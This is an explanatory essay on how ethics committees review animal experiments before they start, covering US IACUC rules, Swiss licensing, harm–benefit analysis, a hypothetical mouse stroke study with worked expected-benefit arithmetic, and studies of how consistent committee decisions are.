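# Review of risky research before it starts: how committees judge necessity, and whether the review works

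## What a review committee decides before an experiment starts

In prospective review, a committee decides whether an experiment may go ahead before it starts. Committees do this for research on animals, human volunteers and dangerous pathogens, and some companies now do something similar before they train their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The reviewers judge from a written plan whether the work is needed and whether its likely benefits justify the harm or risk. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from animal research. In the United States, the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC) at a university or company approves its animal research, and an Institutional Review Board (IRB) does the same for research on people.

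The demand that researchers justify experiments in advance is older than review committees. Early in the nineteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote to the *Morning Chronicle* that he accepted painful medical experiments on dogs if they had "a determinate object, beneficial to mankind" and a fair prospect of attaining it (quoted in Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger, 2024, *Animal Research Regulation*). Britain began to license painful experiments on live animals in 1876. The US Public Health Service made committee review a condition of its grants for research on people in 1966, and Congress required committees for animal research in 1985. In 1986 Britain replaced its 1876 law with the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act, and in 2010 the European Union made weighing harm against benefit central to its directive on laboratory animals.

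### A mouse study of a stroke drug

Suppose a university laboratory wants to test a drug that might protect the brain after an ischaemic stroke, which happens when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. A surgeon will thread a filament into an artery of each of 80 mice and leave it there for 60 minutes. Forty mice will get the drug and forty an inactive injection. After 30 days the team will compare the groups on the corner test, which records whether a mouse that walks into a corner keeps turning to the same side, a sign of lasting damage. This hypothetical design borrows from a real programme, the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), in which six US laboratories tested six candidate treatments on 2,615 rodents. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how SPAN worked.

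The committee works from an application form, in which the applicant states the aim, expected benefit and scientific reasons for using mice, and describes the housing, anaesthesia, pain relief and staff training. The committee can form a fair idea of the harm from this because other laboratories have done the same surgery many times. *A robust and reproducible automated MRI pipeline for quantifying tissue outcomes* reports that 1,772 mice in SPAN survived surgery and entered the main analysis, and that 1,055 of them (60%) had a brain scan on day 30. Deaths explain at least some of the missing scans.

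The committee knows much less about the benefit. It cannot know whether the drug works, because the experiment is meant to find that out. It also cannot know whether the experiment will give a correct answer, or whether anyone will act on it.

### Aim, need and balance

A review committee must answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the aim is worthwhile, whether this experiment is needed to reach it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. A "no" to any of them is a reason to refuse. Swiss reviewers follow a similar order. According to *Animal experimentation*, a page of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, they ask whether an experiment is suitable, necessary and appropriate, and then weigh its expected benefits against the strain on the animals.

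The aim of the stroke drug experiment is easy to defend. Doctors can now dissolve a clot or pull it out, but many patients remain disabled even after the artery reopens. Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, cite an analysis in which about 30% of patients still had poorly supplied brain tissue after a technically successful procedure. Some brain-protecting drugs have shown benefit in particular groups of Chinese patients, but the 2026 US stroke guideline does not recommend such treatment as routine. In practice, committees seldom reconsider the aim. Sena and Currie (2019), in *How our approaches to assessing benefits and harms can be improved*, point out that a funder has usually already judged the research's importance, which may sway the committee.

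An experiment fails the necessity test if its question has already been answered or if a less harmful method could answer it. The committee needs different evidence to check each condition, and if it asks only about alternatives to animals, it will miss cases where the answer already exists.

Earlier studies may already contain the answer an experiment is meant to find, as they did with the drug nimodipine. Doctors tested it on stroke patients because animal results had looked encouraging, but the patients did no better. A Dutch doctor, Janneke Horn, then reviewed all the animal studies and found no benefit there either, according to *How Can Systematic Reviews Teach Us More*. Pooling those studies beforehand could have shown this without testing another animal or patient. Sena and Currie note that in Germany an animal experiment would not get approval if reviewers judged that its question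 had already been answered.

Such a rule needs care because published animal studies are skewed towards positive results. Sena, Currie and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analysis of preclinical studies*, combined 525 publications on 16 stroke treatments and found an average improvement of 30.1%. When they adjusted statistically for some 200 studies that seemed to be missing, presumably because they were never published, the figure fell to 23.3%. Pooling earlier results can therefore mislead as well. According to *What has preclinical systematic review ever done for us?*, reviews of earlier animal work supported magnesium, melatonin and minocycline as stroke treatments, but larger experiments with random allocation and blinding did not confirm this. A committee that had refused those larger experiments as repetition would have left the error uncorrected. For the mouse study,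 the committee should therefore ask how good the earlier experiments were as well as how many there have been.

The other way a proposal can fail is in its method. Cells in a dish or slices of brain tissue might show whether the drug reaches its target and keeps nerve cells alive, but they cannot show whether an animal recovers the use of its limbs. The mice are therefore unnecessary if the laboratory only wants to study the drug's effect on cells, but may be necessary for now if it wants to study recovery. However, Sena and Currie found that committees often have little evidence beyond the applicant's statement that no alternative would work. Lamb and colleagues explain that many funders and regulators also want evidence from an accepted animal model before a large trial in patients, so a laboratory may have to use mice even where the scientific case for them is weak.

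### The 3Rs

The search for a less harmful method is the first of three principles that two British scientists, William Russell and Rex Burch, published in 1959. Reviewers call them the 3Rs. Replacement means avoiding the use of animals, reduction means using fewer, and refinement means making them suffer less. The committee considers replacement when it decides whether the experiment needs animals. If it accepts that some are necessary, reduction and refinement lower the harm it must justify.

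Refinement is the easiest to apply to the mouse study. The committee can ask for better pain relief after surgery or softer bedding, and can question whether every test on the animals is necessary. Sena and Currie cite research on spinal cord injury in which running several tests on the same animals added nothing to the evidence that a treatment worked.

Reduction is harder, because a study can have too few animals as well as too many. According to Sena and Currie, the typical animal study of ischaemic stroke has a statistical power of only 30%, which means it has a 70% chance of missing the effect of a drug that works. A committee that asks for fewer mice could therefore leave the study too small to be useful and waste all of them. The right number also depends on the design. For a trial of one clot-dissolving drug, *Efficacy of Alteplase in a Mouse Model of Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives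 40 animals per group at a single centre and 123 across several centres, where conditions vary more and a positive result would be more convincing.

### Harm–benefit analysis and Bateson's cube

After these adjustments, reviewers weigh the experiment's remaining expected harms against its expected benefits. They call this harm–benefit analysis, though they used to call it cost–benefit analysis. *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments*, by a working group of two laboratory-animal associations, explains why the name changed. An economist can express costs and benefits in money, but there is no common unit for comparing the animals' pain and distress with the benefit to somebody else, usually a future patient.

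In 1986 the biologist Patrick Bateson proposed judging animal experiments by the quality of the research, the likelihood of benefit and the degree of animal suffering. These are the three axes of Bateson's cube. An experiment may go ahead if quality and likelihood of benefit are high and suffering is low, but not if the reverse is true. The more suffering it would cause, the higher the other two must be. Bateson later replaced research quality with a broader axis, the importance of the research. *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions* (Pound and Nicol, 2018) explains this change and adds that committees have found the cube difficult to use in advance.

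In the mouse study, for example, suffering is fairly high, since every animal has brain surgery and a stroke. The study's quality depends on details that the committee can check, such as whether the surgeon knows which mice will get the drug. Nobody knows how likely the study is to lead to a benefit, and the record is poor. In a count from 2006 that Sena and Currie cite, scientists had tried more than 1,000 stroke treatments in animals. Of these, 596 seemed to help, 97 went on to tests in people, and one, the clot-dissolving drug tPA, worked. Animal studies of stroke can still be useful. *Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy* describes how they predicted tPA's benefit, its risk of bleeding and its loss of effect when treatment is delayed.

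Bateson did not mean the cube to fix exact trade-offs, and others have tried to go further. Azilagbetor, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools*, found 17 published aids for harm–benefit analysis. Some calculate a result from scores for harms and benefits, while others guide a discussion. The researchers prefer discussion because scores can give a false sense of objectivity, though they accept that discussion may be inconsistent from one project to the next. Its outcome also depends on who takes part. The British animal welfare charity RSPCA, in its *Harm-benefit analysis*, recommends including people with no stake in the result. Expertise matters too, and a survey of US committee members reported in the NC3Rs' *Considering research reproducibility in harm-benefit analysis* found that 81% of committees had no statistician, the person best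 placed to judge whether 40 mice per group are enough.

### A worked example of expected benefit

A calculation cannot settle the weighing, but it does bring out which guesses carry the verdict. Suppose the committee counts the harm to one mouse in the study as one point, so that the total harm is 80. Suppose it also agrees that a correct answer about the drug, if somebody acts on it, is worth 1,000 points. That covers a correct "no" as well as a correct "yes", since a "no" spares patients a pointless trial. All these numbers are invented. Then:

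expected benefit = chance that the study is valid × chance that its result is used × 1,000

The table gives the expected benefit in points for nine pairs of guesses.

| Chance that the study is valid | Result used: 50% | Result used: 20% | Result used: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 160 | 80 |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 150 | 60 | 30 |

The benefit exceeds the harm of 80 points in five of the nine cells, which favours approval. It is smaller than the harm in three, which favours refusal, and equal to it in one. The mice, the surgery and the drug are the same in every cell. With the most optimistic estimates, in the top left cell, the benefit is five times the harm. With the most sceptical, in the bottom right, it is less than half the harm. The experiment breaks even when the two chances multiplied together equal 8%. If the committee values a correct answer at 500 points instead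 of 1,000, that threshold doubles to 16%.

Some evidence bears on both guesses. Validity depends largely on whether the design includes random allocation, blinding and enough animals. Sena and colleagues report that the stroke drug NXY-059 looked 30% more effective in animal studies without randomisation and blinding than in those with both. As for use, 97 of the 596 promising treatments in the 2006 count (about 16%) reached tests in people. SPAN is one example of how results get used. Five of its six candidates dropped out, and the sixth, uric acid, passed. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* counts that result as support for a planned US trial, although an earlier trial of uric acid in patients had shown no overall effect.

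The formula overrates bad studies because it gives a wrong result a value of zero, when acting on one can do damage, for instance by drawing patients into a futile trial. Suppose this damage counts as a loss of 500 points, and a study has a 30% chance of validity and a 50% chance of use. The expected gain is still 150 points, but the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 500, or 175, so the study does more harm than good on average, even before counting the harm to the mice. On these figures, wider use of the result helps only if the chance of validity is above one third.

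The same arithmetic applies to reduction. A committee cannot judge how many mice are too many without some estimate of how likely the result is to be used. In a hypothetical example that ignores the loss from wrong results, going from 40 to 123 mice per group, in several laboratories, raises the chance of validity from 30% to 80% and the harm from 80 to 246 points. If the chance of use is 50%, the larger study is better, with a surplus of 154 points compared with 70 for the smaller one. If the chance of use is 20%, both studies do more harm than good, and the larger one is worse.

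### Why a high approval rate settles nothing

Committees approve nearly every animal experiment that reaches them. This rate alone cannot show whether review changes which experiments scientists do or how they do them, though critics take it as proof that review is a formality. For example, two committees could each receive 100 proposals a year and approve 98. Committee A sends 70 of its 98 back first, and makes 30 applicants add randomisation and blinding, 25 improve pain relief and 15 change the number of animals. Committee B approves its 98 without changes.

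Suppose both committees review a version of the mouse study without blinding, which has a 30% chance of validity and a 20% chance of use. Its expected benefit is 60 points and its harm is 80. Committee A requires better methods, which raise the chance of validity to 50% and the expected benefit to 100. Committee B approves the original version, and the annual statistics count one more approval for each committee.

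B may still be useful, and the approval rate alone cannot distinguish it from A. Azilagbetor and colleagues give good reasons for a high rate. Researchers know the rules and write their proposals to meet them, funders have already rejected weak projects, and at many institutions an animal welfare officer has helped with the plan. There may be little left to change by the time B meets. A's 70 changes also don't prove that A is good. Azilagbetor and colleagues warn of "modify for approval", in which a committee keeps asking for welfare improvements until the harm looks small, even though the experiment still promises little benefit. They also reject a quota for refusals, because a committee trying to meet one could refuse sound projects or approve unethical ones.

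### Four tests of review

One way to test review is to give the same proposal to a second committee, as researchers have done with US animal committees. If the verdict depends on which committee reads the proposal, chance decides what happens to applicants and animals. But agreement means little when committees approve nearly everything, since two committees that each approved 98% of proposals at random would agree 96% of the time. SPAN unintentionally ran a similar test when the committees at its six laboratories all approved the protocol. Six committees that each approved 98% of proposals at random would all approve the same one 89% of the time. The comparison is more useful for borderline proposals, or when it includes the changes each committee asks for. Even then, two committees that overlook the same problem will agree and both be wrong.

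A planted proposal avoids that problem because the tester knows the right answer. The tester submits a study with a serious flaw, such as a mouse study with no pain relief and no control group, and sees whether the committee objects. Investigators have tried this on ethics boards for human trials. The method covers only the flaws the tester thought to plant, and crude flaws are easier to spot than an overstated benefit. It also can't show whether the committee refuses good work. A few planted proposals prove little, because a committee that catches only 55% of bad proposals will still catch five out of five about one time in twenty.

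Recording what review changes requires only the first and final versions of each proposal. It is harder to decide which changes matter, because a corrected form and a redesigned experiment each count as one change. Azilagbetor and colleagues cite an analysis in which most of the changes committees requested concerned refinement, meaning ways to reduce harm to the animals. Such changes would help the animals, but they would not show whether anyone had questioned the need for the experiment or its likely benefit. Comparing versions also misses any advice the applicant took before submitting, and it cannot show whether the laboratory followed the approved version.

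The last test is to follow up what approved work delivered, as Pound and Nicol did for six treatments. Only this test compares the committee's guesses with what happened. It takes years, and the benefits of a single study are hard to trace. It also encourages people to judge decisions in hindsight. If a committee rightly approves experiments with a 10% chance of success, about nine in ten will fail, and those failures do not show that it was wrong. A success rate well below what the committee had assumed would count against it, but few could check that unless the committee wrote its assumptions down. The test cannot cover refused proposals, because nobody learns what they would have found.

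All four tests start from submitted proposals, so none of them can measure deterrence. Suppose that 40 researchers a year abandon a draft because colleagues tell them that Committee B would never accept it. B would then be stopping far more experiments than its two refusals suggest, and the 98 proposals it approved unchanged would be those left after researchers had dropped the weak ones. Some of the 40 drafts might also have described good experiments that researchers dropped to avoid the paperwork. An investigator could ask researchers what they gave up and why, or compare submissions before and after a rule change, but memories are unreliable, and funding and scientific fashions change over the same period.

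## US animal research committees and the test of their consistency

In the United States, a university or company appoints the committee that reviews its own animal experiments, and no national body approves individual experiments. Whether a study goes ahead could therefore depend on where the researcher works. In 2001 two psychologists tested this by having a second committee review the same protocols (written research plans). Their results are easier to understand alongside the rules, which require a committee to ask much more about pain than about benefit.

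### Which animals and which members

Two sets of federal rules apply to animal research. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces the Animal Welfare Act. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), oversees the Public Health Service Policy, which binds institutions that take research money from the NIH or other Public Health Service agencies.

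The Act does not cover rats, mice or birds bred for research, or any cold-blooded animal, so it leaves out most of the animals in US laboratories. *Should the AWA Cover Rats, Mice, and Birds* (Plous and Herzog, 1999) reports a survey of IACUCs on that question. The Policy applies to all live vertebrates, as Daemen University's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC) Animal Subjects Research Policy* notes. The mouse study of a stroke drug would therefore need a committee's approval at any university with NIH funding. Neither the Act nor the Policy would require a committee for the same surgery at a company that works only with mice and takes no federal money.

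The Act requires at least three members: a chair, a veterinarian with experience of laboratory animals, and a person from outside the institution who represents the community and does not use laboratory animals. The Policy requires five, including a veterinarian, a scientist who has worked with animals, an outsider, and someone whose main concerns are outside science, such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy. One person can fill more than one of these roles, under a provision quoted in *Contribution of the Breadth and Depth of IACUC Membership to Experimental Design* (Mohan, Barbee and Silk, 2018), so a priest with no link to the university can count as both its outsider and its non-scientist.

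Neither set of rules limits the number of animal researchers on a committee. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, obtained the membership lists of the institutions that received the most NIH money in 2010. At the 21 with usable records, the average committee had 23 members. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers, 15% veterinarians, 10% outsiders and 8% non-scientists from the institution. Animal researchers also made up 93% of the chairs.

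Hansen and colleagues argue that this gives animal researchers control of the vote. They also argue that members who will soon need approval for their own protocols have a reason not to offend each other, and they cite studies in which outside members said they felt intimidated or ignored. At least one of the three worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the lists are official records. Hansen and colleagues did not compare the decisions of committees with different memberships, however, and evidence from Sweden gives some reason to doubt that membership explains high approval rates. Half the members of Swedish committees must be laypeople or animal welfare experts, yet those committees also approved a great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, according to Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of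 the Animal Ethics Review Process*.

### What the rules require a committee to ask

An applicant must explain the purpose of the work, the choice of species and the number of animals. The applicant must also show that the animals will suffer no more than the research requires, and state who will do the procedures and when a sick animal will be removed from the study. *Tough decisions about protocol review* (Preisig, Silverman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) lists these topics, along with alternatives to animals and the avoidance of unnecessary duplication. The last two match the two parts of the necessity test, but the rules require little proof. For duplication, the regulations under the Act require the researcher's written assurance.

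Preisig and colleagues report a panel discussion in which officials from the NIH office and the USDA explained how they would apply the rules to hypothetical cases. In one, a researcher wants to run the same ten experiments on each of 24 genetically modified mouse lines. The audience thought this was not duplication, since each line might give a different result. The officials said the committee should make the researcher explain what each line would add.

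Preisig and colleagues note that US rules do not require a harm–benefit analysis, whereas the European Union's directive does. The nearest US equivalent is a government principle that researchers should design procedures with "due consideration of their relevance to human or animal health", to knowledge or to the good of society. This is a weaker requirement, because a project can be relevant and still promise too little benefit to justify the harm.

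The rules on scientific merit are less clear. The regulations under the Act do not permit a committee to prescribe methods or set standards for the design of research, except where the law specifically authorises it. The Policy, however, refers to "sound research design". Mohan and colleagues, two of whom worked at the NIH office, explain that a committee need not assess scientific quality but must ensure that nobody uses animals needlessly in unproductive research. They also quote the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the standard handbook, which says that a committee may conduct or request a scientific review if there is no evidence of one. The rules therefore let a committee rely on a funder's judgement of merit, but do not leave merit to funders alone.

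In practice, few committees seem to assess whether a study's design is valid. In *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025) found only one study of whether they do. That study was American, and it found that such assessments were rare and that members lacked clear guidance on whether to make them.

In another of the panel's cases, a trainee surgeon needs a research project for the training programme and wants to use 20 rats to compare the cost-effectiveness of two kinds of stitches, both already known to work in patients. The institution is funding the project itself, so no outside funder has examined the idea. Under a harm–benefit test, the committee would have to decide whether a small saving in time justifies operating on the rats. The USDA answered that the rules put the committee in a tough position, and that the committee could start by asking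 the trainee exactly what the benefit would be.

Committees can also waive almost any requirement for scientific reasons, though not to save money, and the rules hardly define what counts as an acceptable justification (*Influence of animal pain and distress on judgments of animal research justifiability*).

### Full-committee and designated-member review

A committee can approve a protocol in two ways. In full-committee review, a quorum meets and a majority of those present must vote in favour. Officials expect the members to talk to each other in real time, and regard written comments as a starting point for that discussion.

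In designated-member review, the chair picks one or more qualified members to review a protocol. All committee members must have access to the protocol first, and any of them can insist on a full meeting. If nobody does, the designated reviewer can approve the protocol, require changes or pass it to the full committee. Stephen F. Austin State University's *Full Committee Review* explains that only the full committee can reject a protocol. If an institution handles most of its protocols this way, a high approval rate partly reflects the procedure.

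This method also weakens the membership rules, since the outsider and the non-scientist may never discuss the protocol with anyone. In the panel discussion, the officials accepted designated review as legitimate but said its value depended on the details. They wanted to know whether the chair chose reviewers for their knowledge or used the same people every time, and how outside members' views would reach the reviewer.

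### The 2001 experiment

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) tested consistency in a random sample of 50 US animal research committees (IACUCs). Each committee submitted three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed each of the 150 protocols again. The grant abstract, on the funding database Grantome, describes the aim as the first numerical estimate of how far these committees agree. The original plan also had about 500 individual committee members rate features of each proposal, such as scientific merit and clinical value.

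According to Hansen and colleagues, the committees approved 98% of their own protocols in the first round, which is about 147 of the 150. The second committees approved only "a small percentage", according to Rice's *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (2011), which gives no figure. Plous and Herzog found no statistical relation between the decisions in the two rounds. In most cases where one committee turned a protocol down, the other approved it.

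Reviewers also gave the protocols poor ratings for quality. Rice, an anaesthetist who thinks animal research gets approval too easily, reports that they rated only 45% good or excellent. They could make little or no sense of about 35%, and judged 31% to have little or no value. They found at least one of three faults in 61%: the protocol was hard to understand, had a poor design, or did not give convincing reasons for the type and number of animals. Hansen and colleagues add that committees rated their own protocols much more favourably than outsiders did.

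### How much agreement chance produces

Suppose that two committees each approve 90% of protocols at random. Out of 100 protocols, the first approves 90, and the second approves about 81 of those. The first refuses 10, and the second also refuses about one of them. The committees therefore agree on 82 of the 100 although neither has used any judgement. If their approval rates are p and q, then:

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

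A fair measure of consistency has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. One common statistic, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the two committees in the example, 82% agreement scores 0, 91% scores 0.5 and 100% scores 1. The example also helps explain why most protocols refused by one committee were approved by another. When both approve 90% at random, nine out of ten protocols refused by one will be approved by the other.

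The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the 2001 study. If the home committees refused only three of the 150 protocols, the second committees had almost no refusals to agree with. If the second committees refused half of the protocols, chance alone would produce agreement on about 75. Agreement could reach 78 at most, if they refused all three that the home committees had refused, and that would happen by luck about one time in eight. On these figures, simply comparing approvals and refusals could not have shown that the committees were consistent, however good their judgement was.

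The members' ratings are better evidence, because they varied more than the verdicts. Varga reports that the two sets of reviewers differed significantly on every aspect except the animals' expected pain, the only aspect with detailed criteria. Varga also describes an earlier study, in which Rebecca Dresser had 32 US committees review four invented protocols in 1989. The committees generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to judge whether using animals was justified. Together, the two studies suggest that committees can be consistent when they have a common scale. US rules sort procedures into pain categories, but have no similar categories for benefit.

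### Objections to the study

All 150 protocols were about animal behaviour, and committees might agree more about routine surgery or drug testing. Rice quotes Plous and Herzog's finding that agreement did not exceed chance whether or not the work was painful or ended in the animals' death. This makes it less likely that the result came from trivial proposals, but it does not show how well committees would agree about other kinds of research, such as stroke studies.

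The second committees also lacked local knowledge. A home committee may know that a laboratory has done the same operation safely for ten years, and it can ask the researcher about an unclear passage. A committee elsewhere has only the document, so it has good reason to be stricter. According to a summary in the journal *Animal Welfare*, Plous and Herzog accepted that second opinions were harsher but said this did not fully account for the results. Their reply is reasonable, because a strict outsider should still give the lowest marks to the weakest protocols. But local knowledge could also change the ranking, if the protocols that looked weakest came from laboratories whose work the home committee knew and trusted. Only a study that gave both committees the same background information could settle this.

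The data are also 25 years old, and committees have since had new guidance and much more experience. Plous and Herzog recommended better training for reviewers and a more standard process, which may have improved consistency where institutions adopted them. Nobody appears to have repeated the study. Milford and colleagues found no repeat among 12 empirical studies from December 2012 to June 2024, and Varga's review of earlier work lists none either. The 2001 result is therefore still the main evidence on US committees, but it is a poor guide to how often they disagree today.

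### What members discuss in meetings

Researchers have also studied committees by recording their meetings. In *Decision Making and the IACUC*, Silverman, Lidz and colleagues (2015) analysed full-committee meetings at ten institutions, using transcripts of the discussion of 87 protocols. Preisig and colleagues later published counts of how often members mentioned each topic. The table shows the topics members mentioned most and least often, with the average per protocol (each total divided by 87).

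| Topic | Mentions | Average per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and distress | 816 | 9.4 |
| Procedures | 770 | 8.9 |
| Study design | 659 | 7.6 |
| Whether the form was complete | 561 | 6.4 |
| Animal death, including when to end the study | 543 | 6.2 |
| Skill and experience of staff | 358 | 4.1 |
| Number of animals | 297 | 3.4 |
| Choice of species | 171 | 2.0 |
| Whether the aims justify using animals | 83 | 1.0 |
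| Whether the benefit justifies using animals | 43 | 0.5 |
| Alternatives | 29 | 0.3 |

Members mentioned pain 28 times as often as alternatives, and the completeness of the form 13 times as often as the benefit. Scientists, veterinarians and outside members raised the topics in nearly the same order of frequency. This suggests that adding outsiders may not be enough to bring wider questions into the meeting.

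Members may have considered a topic even if they rarely mentioned it. They tend to talk about what they think is wrong with a protocol, and may say nothing about a benefit that everyone accepts or that the NIH has already judged. The counts are also weak evidence about designated-member review, where there may be no meeting to record. But a lack of discussion is harder to excuse when it comes to alternatives, because members claim to examine them closely. Milford and colleagues compared surveys of members with studies of transcripts and application documents. Members reported thorough searches for alternatives in the surveys, but the studies showed that discussion was sporadic.

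Preisig and colleagues think that members are reluctant to be the first to raise an awkward topic. They cite unpublished data from the recorded meetings showing that when an assigned reviewer or veterinarian mentioned a topic in the opening summary, other members were especially likely to take it up if it was rarely discussed, such as benefit or alternatives. Members may need permission to speak, or reviewers may mention these topics only when a protocol has an obvious problem. A committee could easily find out which by having its first reviewer cover benefit and alternatives every time.

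### Expertise in alternatives

Pippin, Bailey, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals* that more discussion would not help much if no committee member knew what the alternatives were. US rules do not require any member to have expertise in the field under review or in methods that could replace animals. The researchers add that nobody could expect a committee to have this expertise, given how many fields are involved. A committee without it has to rely on the applicant, who has usually built a career on the animal method.

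They also point out that the duty to consider alternatives to painful procedures does not cover animals outside the Act. Preisig and colleagues list alternatives among the topics that applicants must address, but do not distinguish the Act from the Policy. That distinction matters most for mice and rats. Pippin and colleagues conclude that funders and journals should treat committee approval only as evidence that a study met its legal requirements.

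The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal research, publicised the paper in *Audit Published in Research Integrity and Peer Review Identifies Key Failings* (2025). It claims that committees seldom search for alternatives, and search inadequately when they do. The group's position is a reason for caution about that claim, but the point about expertise follows from the membership rules. The *Guide* partly addresses that point by allowing committees to consult outside experts, though this helps only if a committee recognises that it needs one.

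### Changes made before the vote

Defenders of the system say that the final vote does not show most of a committee's work. Montana State University's *Protocol Review Process*, for instance, lets the committee return a protocol for changes before it meets and again at the meeting. Even Rice accepts that committees do not approve every protocol as submitted. He quotes Larry Carbone, a veterinarian and long-serving committee member, who wrote that IACUCs do not "function by rejecting animal protocols".

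Complaints from researchers support part of this defence. An opinion article in The Scientist, *How regulation hamstrings animal research*, describes committees asking so many questions that protocols are delayed for months. In one case, a committee refused to let researchers withhold water from mice overnight, although hundreds of published studies had used the method. The article presents the refusal as evidence of ignorance, but it also shows that the committee was willing to change how an experiment was done.

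There are few figures on how often this happens. In the Swedish records that Varga describes, committees approved 18.1% of applications only after changes, most of which were refinements. Several of these applications were renewals of projects that had passed review before, so committees sometimes asked for better conditions than they had previously accepted. Neither Varga nor Milford and colleagues report a comparable count for the United States.

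The defence is also stronger for some questions than for others. Preisig and colleagues expect committees to require changes mainly on matters that are easy to judge objectively, such as statistics, the choice of anaesthetic and how often staff check the animals. Researchers are less likely to have to explain the benefit or the lack of an alternative.

Revision also affects how to read the 2001 study. In their abstract, Plous and Herzog describe the protocols only as ones that each committee had "recently reviewed", so the second committees may have seen either first drafts or final approved versions. If they saw approved versions, the basic faults that reviewers found in 61% of the protocols remained after the home committees' review. If they saw first drafts, the home committees may already have corrected some of those faults.

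## Swiss licences for animal experiments

Swiss law, unlike US law, forbids harmful animal experiments unless their expected benefit outweighs the harm. The Swiss Animal Welfare Act limits such experiments to the "indispensable minimum", and researchers must show that theirs fall within it. This strict wording does not guarantee that reviewers will refuse experiments that lack good evidence of benefit. Four researchers looked for safeguards against bias in 1,277 approved applications and found few. But in 2006 the committee in Zürich opposed two monkey experiments, and the country's highest court eventually agreed with it.

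### The route to a licence

A researcher applies for a licence by submitting Form A to the canton, the regional government. The institution's animal welfare officer first checks that the form is complete. The cantonal authority then sends it to the canton's committee on animal experiments, which can ask for more information before it recommends a decision. The authority makes the decision, and a licence lasts at most three years, according to *Requirements for animal experiments and laboratory animal facilities*, a guide from the Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office (FSVO), which supervises the cantons.

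The canton appoints the committee, so its members do not answer to the applicant's employer, whereas members of US committees often do. *2C_421/2008* (2009), one of the Federal Supreme Court's (Bundesgericht) two rulings on the monkey experiments, describes the committee's role under the law of the time. Members had to be experts independent of the authority and had to include representatives of animal protection organisations. The authority could overrule the committee only for good reasons, which it had to give to the committee.

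Reviewers sort experiments into four degrees of severity. Watching animals in their usual housing is degree 0, and taking one blood sample from a mouse's tail is degree 1. Surgery that temporarily impairs an animal is degree 2, and transplanting a tumour that spreads is degree 3. Committees do not usually see degree 0 experiments, though these still need a licence. The mouse study of a stroke drug would probably be degree 3, because a stroke can do lasting harm.

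When an experiment ends, the researcher must report how severely it affected the animals, so the authority can compare the actual harm with the harm it expected. The FSVO's list of what these reports contain does not include a similar rating of the experiment's benefit.

### Two meanings of "indispensable"

The Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences' guide for applicants, *Weighing of interests for proposed animal experiments* (2022), explains that an experiment must be indispensable in two ways. It must be "instrumentally" indispensable, meaning that it is a suitable way to reach its aim and no milder way would do. It must also be indispensable for its goal, meaning that the expected knowledge is important enough to justify the strain on the animals. This second requirement is the Swiss form of harm–benefit analysis, and an excellent experiment that fully applies the 3Rs can still fail it.

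The guide divides the applicant's task into six steps. For the stroke study, the team would have to:

1. explain why the experiment is suitable, including how far a blocked artery in a mouse resembles a human stroke and how the design prevents bias;
2. explain why it is necessary, by showing that cells in a dish, fewer mice or gentler methods would not be enough;
3. summarise the aim and the gap in knowledge that the study would fill;
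4. list every strain on the mice and rate the total as low, moderate, high or very high;
5. rate the expected contribution to knowledge on the same scale, allowing for the chance of failure;
6. weigh the two ratings and explain why the experiment should go ahead.

The form's question about necessity covers only the 3Rs. Applicants use a separate part of the form, on the current state of research, to show that nobody has already answered their research question. A committee therefore has to read both parts to apply the whole necessity test.

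Swiss law also counts some harms that the animal may not feel. The Act protects an animal's dignity, which an experiment can injure by humiliating the animal, using it excessively as a tool, or greatly changing its appearance or abilities. For example, the guide treats breeding hairless mice with weak immune systems as a strain even if good care keeps them comfortable. It also lists procedures that cause paralysis, so the stroke team might have to justify the loss of movement separately from the pain.

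The expected benefit of an experiment must be to human or animal health, knowledge of the basic processes of life, or the protection of the natural environment. Applicants rate both the benefit and the strain, and the guide says they should apply only if they judge that the benefit outweighs the strain. Every application the committee receives therefore already contains an argument for approval. The guide also suggests wording for that argument, which helps newcomers but could make weak applications harder to recognise.

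### Why bias reduces the expected benefit

Bias makes a study less likely to give a correct answer, which lowers its expected benefit without reducing the harm to the animals. For example, if the person who scores the corner test knows which mice received the drug, a useless drug may appear to work. A committee cannot judge how much knowledge an experiment is likely to produce unless it knows how the team will prevent bias.

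Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, checked how much Swiss authorities knew about applicants' measures against bias. They looked for seven common measures in 1,277 applications that cantons had approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and counted a measure if it appeared in any experiment in an application. Even so, 711 applications (56%) described none of the seven, and no application described all of them. Applications for the most severe experiments, which need the strongest justification, did no better overall than the rest.

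The study gave an unusual view of what reviewers see. Kimmelman singled it out in *The PLOS Biology XV Collection* because reviewers normally make such decisions in private.

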